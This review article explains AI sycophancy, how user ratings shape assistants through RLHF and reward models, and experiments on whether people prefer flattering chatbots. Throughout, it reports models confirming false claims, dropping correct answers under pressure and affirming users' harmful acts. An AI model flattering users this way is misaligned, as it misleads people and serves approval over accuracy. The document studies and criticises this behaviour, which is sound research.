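# Honest AI feedback and user satisfaction, and why people may prefer agreeable assistants

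## What counts as flattery, and how user approval reaches a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, comment on people's work and give advice. Each is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue a piece of writing. A raw language model makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further, and much of that training depends on people saying which answers they like. People do not always like the answer that serves them best, so an assistant trained and tested on their approval may learn to agree with them when it should correct them.

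Flattery means agreeing with, praising or giving way to a user when the facts or merits do not warrant it. Researchers call this sycophancy. User approval means any measured sign that users like a response, such as a rating, a choice between two responses, reported trust or a return visit.

### The forms it takes

In an invented example, a user wants to leave her job and sell baking kits by subscription. She sends an assistant her business plan, says she has worked on it for months and is proud of it, and asks for an opinion. Each subscriber pays $60 a month for four boxes. Contents and packaging cost $8 a box, or $32 a month. Delivery costs $9 a box, but the plan counts only one delivery a month. It therefore shows a monthly cost of $41 and a profit of $19 per subscriber. With all four deliveries included, the cost is $68, so she would lose $8 a month on each subscriber.

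The simplest way to flatter her is to agree with a false claim. She writes that each subscriber earns her $19, and the assistant confirms it. This form is easy to test because the claim has a right answer. An assistant can also give a correct answer at first, then abandon it when the user objects. It points out the missing deliveries, she replies that she has ten years in retail and the numbers are fine, and it apologises and accepts the $19. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual test for this, in which a model picks an answer, a simulated user objects, and researchers record whether the model switches.

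Overpraise concerns the work, as when the assistant calls the plan one of the strongest it has seen. This can happen even when the main judgment is sound. A reply might correctly report the delivery error and still call her a born entrepreneur based on one spreadsheet.

Other forms of flattery contain no calculation to check. Suppose she mentions that she has put the couple's joint savings into stock without telling her husband, and the assistant endorses her conduct by praising her for backing herself. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A visitor to a park without bins had left rubbish bags hanging on a branch, and OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". An assistant can also accept a doubtful framing. Suppose she asks how to reach 1,000 subscribers by summer and gets a competent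 marketing plan. Every sentence in it may be true, but the plan accepts the idea that more subscribers mean more profit, when 1,000 subscribers would lose her $8,000 a month.

Cheng and colleagues group these cases under the sociological idea of face, the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by praising her or by not correcting her, and Cheng and colleagues count either as sycophancy when it is excessive. Their 2025 framework, ELEPHANT, measures five such behaviours. The 2026 version has four dimensions, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026) lists as validation, indirectness, framing and moral.

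An assistant can flatter without saying "you're right". In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a reply wrongly endorses from how it shows that endorsement, which can include leaving out an awkward concern or hedging about a settled question. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) add the buried objection, in which a reply opens with "the draft looks good" and puts the decisive problem among minor edits. In the baking case, such a reply would mention the delivery error only after the advice on fonts.

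Sycophancy can also make feedback too harsh. If the plan were sound but she called it worthless, an assistant that agreed would be flattering her opinion by underrating her work.

### Why agreement alone proves nothing

If she had counted the deliveries properly, "yes, $19" would be the correct answer. Agreement is warranted when the user is right, and so is respect for a preference that is hers to hold. If she would rather earn less and work for herself, the assistant has nothing to correct. A test that counts how often an assistant agrees therefore measures very little unless someone also judges whether the agreement was warranted.

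Bhattacharjee and colleagues build that judgment into their grading by labeling each claim a user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. Her $19 figure is invalid. Her forecast that half her customers will recommend the kits is unsupported unless she has data. Her account of a boss who shouted at her is unverifiable, but that is no reason to doubt it. They also record how much harm an error in each direction would do, since wrongly attacking a good plan is harmful too.

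Changes of position need the same care. If she produces a courier contract showing that $9 covers all four deliveries, the assistant should withdraw its objection. Pulipaka and colleagues have one rule for resisting pressure and another for updating on evidence. But pressure and evidence can be hard to separate. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the prompts researchers use to provoke sycophancy may contain valid evidence, so a switch can be a rational update. Her ten years in retail, for example, are some reason to believe her about courier prices, but no reason to accept that four deliveries at $9 each cost $9 in total.

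A wrong "yes" may also come from ignorance. If a model cannot do the sum, confirming the $19 is an error but not sycophancy. To exclude such cases, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn these cautions into a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold:

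1. The user gives a cue, such as a stated belief, an assumption or a view of herself.
2. The response shifts towards that cue, by agreeing, by praising without grounds, or by carrying on as though an assumption were true.
3. The shift makes the response worse as a guide to the truth, for example because a needed correction is missing.

The marketing plan for 1,000 subscribers meets all three conditions without containing a false statement. The third condition matters most, but reasonable people will disagree about it because it requires deciding which corrections were needed. Definitions also vary in whether praise must be undeserved to count. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts exaggerated praise of the user whether or not she deserves it, so its figures for praise do not measure quite the same thing as those from a grader that first assesses merit.

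### Warmth is a separate matter

Warmth is a friendly, caring way of speaking. It can accompany a correction as easily as a compliment, as four possible replies to the baking plan show.

| Manner and content | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warm and correcting | "You've put months into this, and I can see why you're proud of it. Before you resign, though, look at delivery: you've paid for one box a month and you're sending four. Counting all four, you lose $8 on every subscriber. Shall we work out a price that covers it?" |
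| Cold and correcting | "The delivery cost is wrong. Four boxes cost $36 a month, not $9. You lose $8 per subscriber." |
| Warm and flattering | "I love how much heart you've put into this! The numbers work, and you've earned this leap. Go for it!" |
| Neutral and flattering | "The plan is well constructed. A margin of $19 per subscriber is adequate, and the business is ready to launch." |

The neutral, flattering reply is probably the most dangerous of the four, because nothing in its tone would put her on her guard. The cold correction gives her the fact she needs but ignores everything else she said. Pulipaka and colleagues call this failure the paternalism trap, and they score acknowledgement of feelings separately from sycophancy so that a model cannot improve its score just by being cold. They also say that acknowledgement should reflect what the user said, without inventing distress.

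They object that ELEPHANT scores emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy, so a kind and accurate reply can lose marks for its kindness. Cheng and colleagues count validation because reassurance without critique may comfort people now and leave them dependent later. They also compare models with human advisers instead of treating every comforting phrase as a fault. Still, validation in the ordinary sense means telling users that their feelings, actions or views are justified, and sometimes they are. For example, her pride in months of work is justified, even though her profit margin is not.

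OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave. The assistant may empathise with why a user holds a view but must not change its stance solely to agree. It should be "a firm sounding board" when critiquing a user's work, and it must not tell even white lies to make someone feel better.

### What each measure of approval can miss

Suppose the warm, flattering reply delights the baking entrepreneur. The several ways to record that reaction would not all measure the same thing.

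Users usually give a rating, whether a score out of seven or a thumbs-up, straight after reading, before they have lost any money by acting on the feedback. The rating also doesn't show whether the user liked the tone, the length or the verdict. Many users of a live product never press the button. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, the company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

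Asking people to choose between two responses makes them compare, which helps when everyone would otherwise give four stars out of five. But the choice may not show how strong the preference is, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A near-tie and a strong preference are both recorded as "A over B". People may also choose A when neither response is good. The comparison can give users information they normally lack, since a reader who sees the correction next to the compliment learns about the delivery error before choosing.

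Reported trust measures whether people find the assistant reliable or would act on its advice. This seems closer to what matters, but trust is valuable only when it tracks accuracy, and she can trust the $19 figure completely even if it is wrong. If she answers a questionnaire before the first courier bill arrives, her answers can't show whether her trust is well placed.

When people say they intend to return to an assistant, they are predicting their own behaviour, and they lose nothing if they are wrong. Companies measure actual return as retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. But people come back for many reasons, including habit, an employer's subscription, or a problem the first answer caused. Someone whose problem the assistant solved in one go may have no reason to return that week. A return three weeks later is also hard to trace to any single reply.

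Who gives the approval matters as well. Some datasets come from users voting on answers to their own questions. Others come from paid workers, who choose as if they had written the request but have not, for example, spent months on the plan it asks about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what judgment the task calls for.

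### How an assistant is made

Development starts with pretraining, which does not directly involve user approval. Over weeks or months, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then continues into scraps of internet text.

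The model is next fine-tuned on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. User approval can affect this stage only indirectly, through the writers' idea of a pleasing answer or through tendencies that an older model learned from its own users.

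User approval reaches a model explicitly through preference labels. A preference label records a person's judgment of which of two or more responses is better. When the labeller is hired, the label stands in for the approval of real users. If a labeller compares the warm, flattering reply to the baking plan with the cold correction and picks the flattering one, the label doesn't record whether she missed the delivery error or noticed it but disliked the correction's brusque tone more.

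The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that learns from many such labels to give any response a score. A common method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If warm replies in the data also tend to be flattering, the reward model may learn to reward both qualities, because the labels don't separate them. One way to look for this problem is to measure the reward gap, which is the average reward for responses that agree with a user's false claim minus the average reward for responses that correct it. A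 positive gap means that agreeing responses score higher on average.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole process, from collecting people's judgments to adjusting the assistant, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising too hard for it can favour responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference labels, so the labellers' approval still influences the assistant.

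Approval is seldom the only reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers also use verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, which depend only on whether the answer is correct. Other developers have an AI judge compare answers, which is cheaper but can pass on the judge's biases. OpenAI describes a weighted mix of rewards covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. It has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a separate reward, so users' approval can influence this stage of training without a hired labeller.

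Before release, the company puts the candidate model through test questions, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff. It then runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. At this stage, user approval helps decide which model the public gets but doesn't change the model itself. A candidate that training accidentally made flattering can score better on these measures and be chosen for release.

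When a company releases an assistant, it sets the default personality, which is the tone and degree of agreement the assistant shows if the user changes no settings. After release, user approval can reach the model in one last way. Companies collect feedback and usage data from current users and use them in the next update, which involves new labels and often a revised reward model. The baking entrepreneur's delighted thumbs-up can be part of that data well before she receives her first courier bill.

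## Experiments in which people preferred the agreeable assistant

### What people ask for

When researchers ask people in advance what they want from an AI assistant, few ask for flattery. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and the behaviour it should avoid. A researcher coded each answer by the values it mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers. A broad category covering helpfulness, friendliness and care appeared in 23%, and politeness in 22%. No answers were coded under self-respect or social recognition, the two categories closest to a wish for praise.

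People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced facts or expert consensus. Others wanted all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought political correctness kept out. Many asked the assistant to admit when it was unsure. An assistant could do most of this and still praise a bad business plan. A few people even asked for something close to agreement. One wanted the assistant to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another wanted responses that matched their religious views.

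The answers averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first. Two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but truthfulness led by so much that coding errors are unlikely to explain its lead. A bigger limitation is that the question was about assistants in general. In the experiments that follow, people read a particular assistant's responses or chatted with it, often about something they had done themselves, and then rated it.

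### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often assistants take the user's side. The researchers, some of whom also built ELEPHANT, tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The forum's readers vote on who was at fault in each dispute, and the researchers picked only posts where the vote went against the writer. The models sided with those writers in 51% of cases and affirmed 47% of the harmful acts.

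News reports usually repeat a different figure, that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* turned this into "49 percent more likely", which would mean that if humans affirmed 40 users in 100, the models affirmed about 60. The true gap is much wider, because the underlying figures are percentage points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that human advisers affirmed the user in 39% of the advice requests and the models in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. The models' average is 48 points higher than the human rate and more than twice as large. For the forum posts, the human rate is zero by design, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The overall figure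 is almost certainly in percentage points too, since the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47) average to about 49.

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, however, the researchers counted only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected what the user had done. In the advice set, this excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies. When every reply is counted, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user about 19% of the time, compared with about 12% for the human advisers, and two of the smaller models did so no more often than the humans. The models usually sided with the user when they took a side, but most of the time they didn't take one. The tests date from March to August 2025, and the newest model tested was GPT-5.

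The group then registered its analysis plans and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four forum disputes in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side or blamed the writer. The second experiment, with 801 people, used the same disputes but told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

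The table gives the estimated difference between the flattering reply and the critical one, in points on scales that run up to seven.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
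| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Every measure of user approval rose with flattery. Cheng and colleagues also report the differences as percentages, such as a 9% to 15% increase in rated quality and a 13% increase in intention to return. These percentages describe increases in the average score, not in the number of people who would return.

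The last two rows show the downside of the flattery people preferred. In the live chat, flattery changed people's opinion of their own conduct about twice as much as their opinion of the chatbot. The effect also appeared in their messages to the other person in the dispute, where 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its integrity 1.09 points higher than those who thought an AI had, a larger difference than flattery made. But labeling the reply as human or AI did not change how far the flattering reply shifted participants' judgment of the dispute.

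### Was it the tone?

Flattering replies are often friendly too, so people might have liked the friendly tone rather than the flattery. To test this, Cheng and colleagues wrote every reply in the first experiment in two styles, one plain and machine-like, the other chatty, like a message from a close friend. The style made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

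The friendly style did make some difference to trust. The estimates in the first column of the table appear to describe the plain replies, where flattery added 0.61 points to trust in the adviser's integrity. The friendly style reduced that advantage by 0.57 points, so when both replies sounded like a friend, people thought the one that blamed them had about as much integrity as the one that excused them. The estimate of this reduction is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 points to almost none, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Averaged over the two styles, the differences in Cheng and colleagues' preprint are smaller than those in the table, at 0.42 points for quality and 0.54 for intention to return.

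People rated flattery above criticism even when both were plainly worded, so tone can't explain the whole preference. A friendly manner may still help critics regain some of the trust they lose by criticizing.

In the live experiment, neither chatbot assessed what the user had actually done, and this problem is harder to dismiss. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" while remaining polite and empathic, and the flattering chatbot had the opposite instructions. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some of these users had probably done little wrong, which would make the "non-sycophantic" chatbot's criticism of them unfair.

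The preference looks rather modest, since people rated blanket approval only about half a point higher than blanket condemnation. An honest adviser, which would have agreed with some users and disagreed with others, might have scored closer to the approving assistant or even above it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

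### A neutral rival

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States between January and April 2026. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format. The researchers instructed the flattering version to agree with and support the user's views. For the neutral version, the model first wrote an ordinary reply, and a second pass removed any validating or affirming language, because the researchers expected even the ordinary reply to lean towards the user. Two of the studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

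In the first study, as in the PRISM survey, people said what they wanted. Each of 228 participants described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important various kinds of support would be if they talked to someone close to them, and the others did the same for a chatbot. Emotional support and recognition of their strengths mattered much less to people when the adviser was a chatbot. The differences were 0.77 and 0.64 in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ratings of practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly.

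In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. The flattering one scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54), on recognition of strengths (d = 0.73) and on giving people certainty about what to do next (d = 0.39). The two scored almost the same on practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

A third study asked 592 people what they expected from a later talk with a friend, partner or relative about the same problem. After using the flattering chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel they had already talked the problem through (d = 0.26). Someone who feels this way may skip the conversation in which a friend would have pointed out the problem.

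### Three weeks of advice

The results described so far come from a single reading or conversation, but flattery might please people at first and annoy them later. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,364 people over three weeks. Three groups each held 12 conversations with a chatbot, which was flattering for one group, neutral for another and challenging for the third. A fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

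The preference lasted throughout the three weeks. Compared with the other two groups, people with the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to follow the advice. Although the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, people with the flattering and neutral chatbots felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and the feeling grew faster among those with the flattering one.

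Every week the participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot and how inclined they were to take it to close friends and family. The flattering group remained slightly more inclined to turn to friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The flattering group also ended up a little less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people.

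These effects are small. The flattering chatbot had no significant effect on intellectual humility, and it did not lead people to rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person.

Dropout is the trial's closest measure of whether people stay with an assistant. About 16% of the people with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. But participants were paid for their time and earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so anyone who disliked the challenging chatbot had a reason to continue that ordinary users don't have.

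Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether flattery turns people against the other side in a conflict. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The *Science* experiments found large effects on judgment, but the questions were different, so both results can be right. The *Science* experiments also had no group that received no advice, so part of the gap they found may have come from critical replies lowering people's confidence rather than from flattery raising it.

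### A free choice between three styles

Ratings from separate groups cannot show which chatbot people would pick if they could compare them. In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation about their own situation with each of the three chatbots, which appeared in random order and were labelled only as Models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one.

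If people had chosen at random, each chatbot would have received a third of the votes. The winner received far more votes than either of the others, which split the remaining 227 votes 125 to 102, as the published test statistic implies. The order of the conversations made no difference, and the preference held whatever topic people discussed.

The reasons people gave match the earlier ratings. Those who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The share who said their choice gave the most useful advice did not differ significantly between the three groups.

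A majority chose the flattering chatbot, but 45.4% of participants preferred one that stayed neutral or argued with them, after only three turns with each. The question may also have favoured flattery, because someone might want to continue chatting with one assistant but take a contract or a business plan to another. The baking entrepreneur, for example, could enjoy hearing about her courage and want a different assistant to check her delivery costs.

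This comparison probably isolates the effect of agreement best, because all three chatbots had the same instructions on tone. However, the step that removed validating language from the neutral replies may also have removed some ordinary kindness, such as a remark that a situation sounds hard. If so, people preferred the flattering replies partly for their warmth.

### The accurate persona and the default one

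Unlike the comparisons above, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an assistant with no instructions about how far to agree. It compared four personas of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The default persona had no added instructions. The "objective" persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The softly flattering persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and the strongly flattering one never told users that they were wrong.

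The researchers ran standard tests on the personas before any person used them. On general-knowledge questions with no pressure from a user, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had not changed the model's general knowledge. The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which people commonly hold false beliefs, and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. At the end of these exchanges, the objective persona still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default persona, 44.7% for the softly flattering one and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

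For the user ratings, 200 people each discussed three political and social questions with one of the personas: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the conversation on five-point scales. The objective persona scored lower than the default one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored significantly lower than both flattering personas for respect and satisfaction. For trust, Naveed and Fain report a significant difference only between the objective and default personas.

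The flattering personas, however, did no better than the default, which had the highest average score for both satisfaction and trust, though none of the differences between them was significant. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. But these results provide no evidence that people want more flattery than an ordinary assistant already provides.

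One likely reason is that the default persona was already quite flattering. On one set of opinion questions, it matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the default persona's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed any difference. The figure was 90.4% for the strongly flattering persona and 65.2% for the objective one.

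Naveed and Fain point out that their experiment can't show that users prefer an inaccurate assistant, although the paper's title could be read that way. The accuracy figures come from TruthfulQA and the ratings from conversations about public policy, so no participant rated the strongly flattering persona highly after seeing it abandon a correct answer. The policy questions have no correct answer, and some participants may have given the objective persona lower ratings for arguing with a view they were entitled to hold.

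The personas also differed in tone. The objective persona had instructions to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while both flattering personas had instructions to be warm. The low score for respect could reflect the disagreement, the brusqueness or both, and Naveed and Fain say their design cannot separate the two.

People changed their opinion rating in roughly 37% of conversations, with no significant difference between personas. They lost confidence more often with the objective persona (13.9% of conversations) than with the default (3.6%), though this result weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

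Earlier work on politics found stronger effects. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by the psychologist Steve Rathje and his colleagues. The first compared flattering and non-flattering chatbots based on GPT-4o. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, flattering political conversations left people with more extreme attitudes and more certainty about them. The increase in people's belief that they were better than average did not recur in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which covered personal topics and used a neutral chatbot for comparison.

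Naveed and Fain also studied feedback on people's own work, which is closer to the baking plan. Another 198 people drafted two emails, one of them a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback. Users of the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the softly flattering persona. A language model graded the final emails as about equally good in all four groups. Most participants rated their English as advanced and the task was easy, so honest criticism could do little to improve the emails. The experiment did not ask people to rate the feedback, so it doesn't show whether they resent honest comments on their own drafts as much as on their opinions.

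### How large the preference is

The average differences are real but moderate, and individual ratings vary widely. In the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering chatbot's quality rating was 0.46 points higher than that of the critical chatbot, which condemned everyone who used it. The confidence interval ran from 0.27 to 0.66. For a sample of 800, an interval of that width implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve and one user of each chatbot is picked at random, the flattering chatbot would get the higher rating about 59% of the time and the critical one about 41%.

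The same calculation for intention to return gives almost the same result. Each person used only one chatbot, so the 59% figure does not mean that 59% of individuals prefer flattery. In the choice study, the only one of these experiments in which each person tried every style, the majority for flattery was also modest.

The objective persona seems to have lowered satisfaction more. The drop of 0.64 points is 16% of the range of a five-point scale, while 0.46 points is about 8% of the range of a seven-point scale. This is not enough to conclude that people mind an objective assistant more than one that calls them immoral, because the tasks were different, the objective persona was also terser than the other personas, and the sample was a quarter of the size.

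How strongly people seem to prefer a flattering assistant depends a great deal on what it is compared with. Compared with an assistant that condemns the user, a flattering one scores higher on every measure of approval and strongly affects how people see their own conduct. Compared with a neutral assistant, it still does better on mood and on making people feel understood, but the two score about the same on information. Naveed and Fain detected no benefit from making an assistant more flattering than a current default one.

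A company may gain little approval by making an ordinary assistant more flattering, since the default already agrees so much. Making it as blunt as the objective persona could noticeably lower its ratings, at least those that users give straight after a conversation. An assistant that corrects people warmly and agrees with them when they are right would fall between the two. In these experiments, the closest example was the friendly but critical reply to the four imagined disputes, and people trusted its integrity about as much as the flattering assistant's.

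## Experiments in which flattery lowered trust or gained nothing

In several experiments, flattery lowered users' trust in the assistant, or users rated the flattering assistant no higher than one that corrected them. Most of these studies are small and some have serious flaws, but they are useful because they cover factors that the experiments favourable to flattery mostly did not, such as whether users ever find out that the assistant was wrong.

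### Compliments can give agreement away

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot opened with a balanced overview and asked what the participant thought. It then either took the participant's side, telling supporters about the benefits and sceptics about the risks, or kept presenting both sides. Its manner was either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional. Each participant used one of the four combinations.

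Afterwards, participants rated whether the replies felt artificial, whether they seemed insincere, and whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang combined these ratings into an authenticity score out of seven, with higher scores meaning the chatbot seemed more genuine.

| Manner | Gives both sides | Takes the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

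Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more genuine and the complimentary one less so. Sun and Wang's explanation is that people take one pleasant signal at face value but grow suspicious of the chatbot's motives when several arrive together, such as constant agreement and praise. In the group that got both, 26 people voiced such doubts, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". One man noticed that the neutral chatbot kept agreeing with him but attributed this to the quality of his arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

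Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowers trust in a complimentary chatbot and raises it in a neutral one, but their evidence for this is indirect. The result in the table concerns authenticity, and they link it to trust through a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Through authenticity, the estimated effect of agreement on trust in the chatbot's competence was 0.16 points lower when the chatbot was complimentary than when it was neutral. But agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which Sun and Wang estimate raised the same kind of trust by 0.25 points. Compliments also helped by making the chatbot feel more like human company. These estimates come from separate models and can't be added together, but they leave open the possibility that people trusted the complimentary, agreeable chatbot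 about as much as the balanced one overall.

The effect on authenticity is modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores (p = 0.033), and comes from one topic. Participants also rated the two manners almost equally complimentary, at 4.97 and 4.81 out of seven.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides people's impressions of a flattering chatbot into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. People trusted the chatbot less when they found it more obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more when they found it more excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These correlations suggest that people object to fawning more than to being agreed with, although someone who already distrusted a chatbot might call it fawning for that reason.

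### Telling people about the flattery

If noticing flattery lowers people's trust in a chatbot, a warning about flattery should lower it too, just as clumsy compliments do. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with the same flattering version of GPT-4o. Some participants saw no banner above the chat. Others saw one of three banners: a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

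The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The warning about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18), trust in its performance (d = −0.11) and intention to return (d = −0.15), but it did not make people feel less understood. None of the banners measurably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

This is the cleanest test of visibility because only the banner changed, but the effects are small. In the live chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised intention to return by roughly a third of a standard deviation, so a warning would undo less than half of that gain. The comparison is rough, and the warning experiment had no honest chatbot. On these numbers, a flattering assistant with a warning would probably still get higher ratings than one that condemned the user.

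People who were warned about the chatbot marked it down but went on believing it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot when they stop to judge it, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which the warning left intact. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

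### When the right answer comes out

In an early experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants wrote down an answer, consulted a language model and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, while the others used a custom version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to use the model for the first question but could skip it for the other two.

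In the control group, 47 of 50 people (94%) used ChatGPT and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) in the group given the sycophantic version. Participants also filled in an eight-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Reported trust fell on every item in the sycophantic group, by less than one point on a five-point scale, and rose in the control group.

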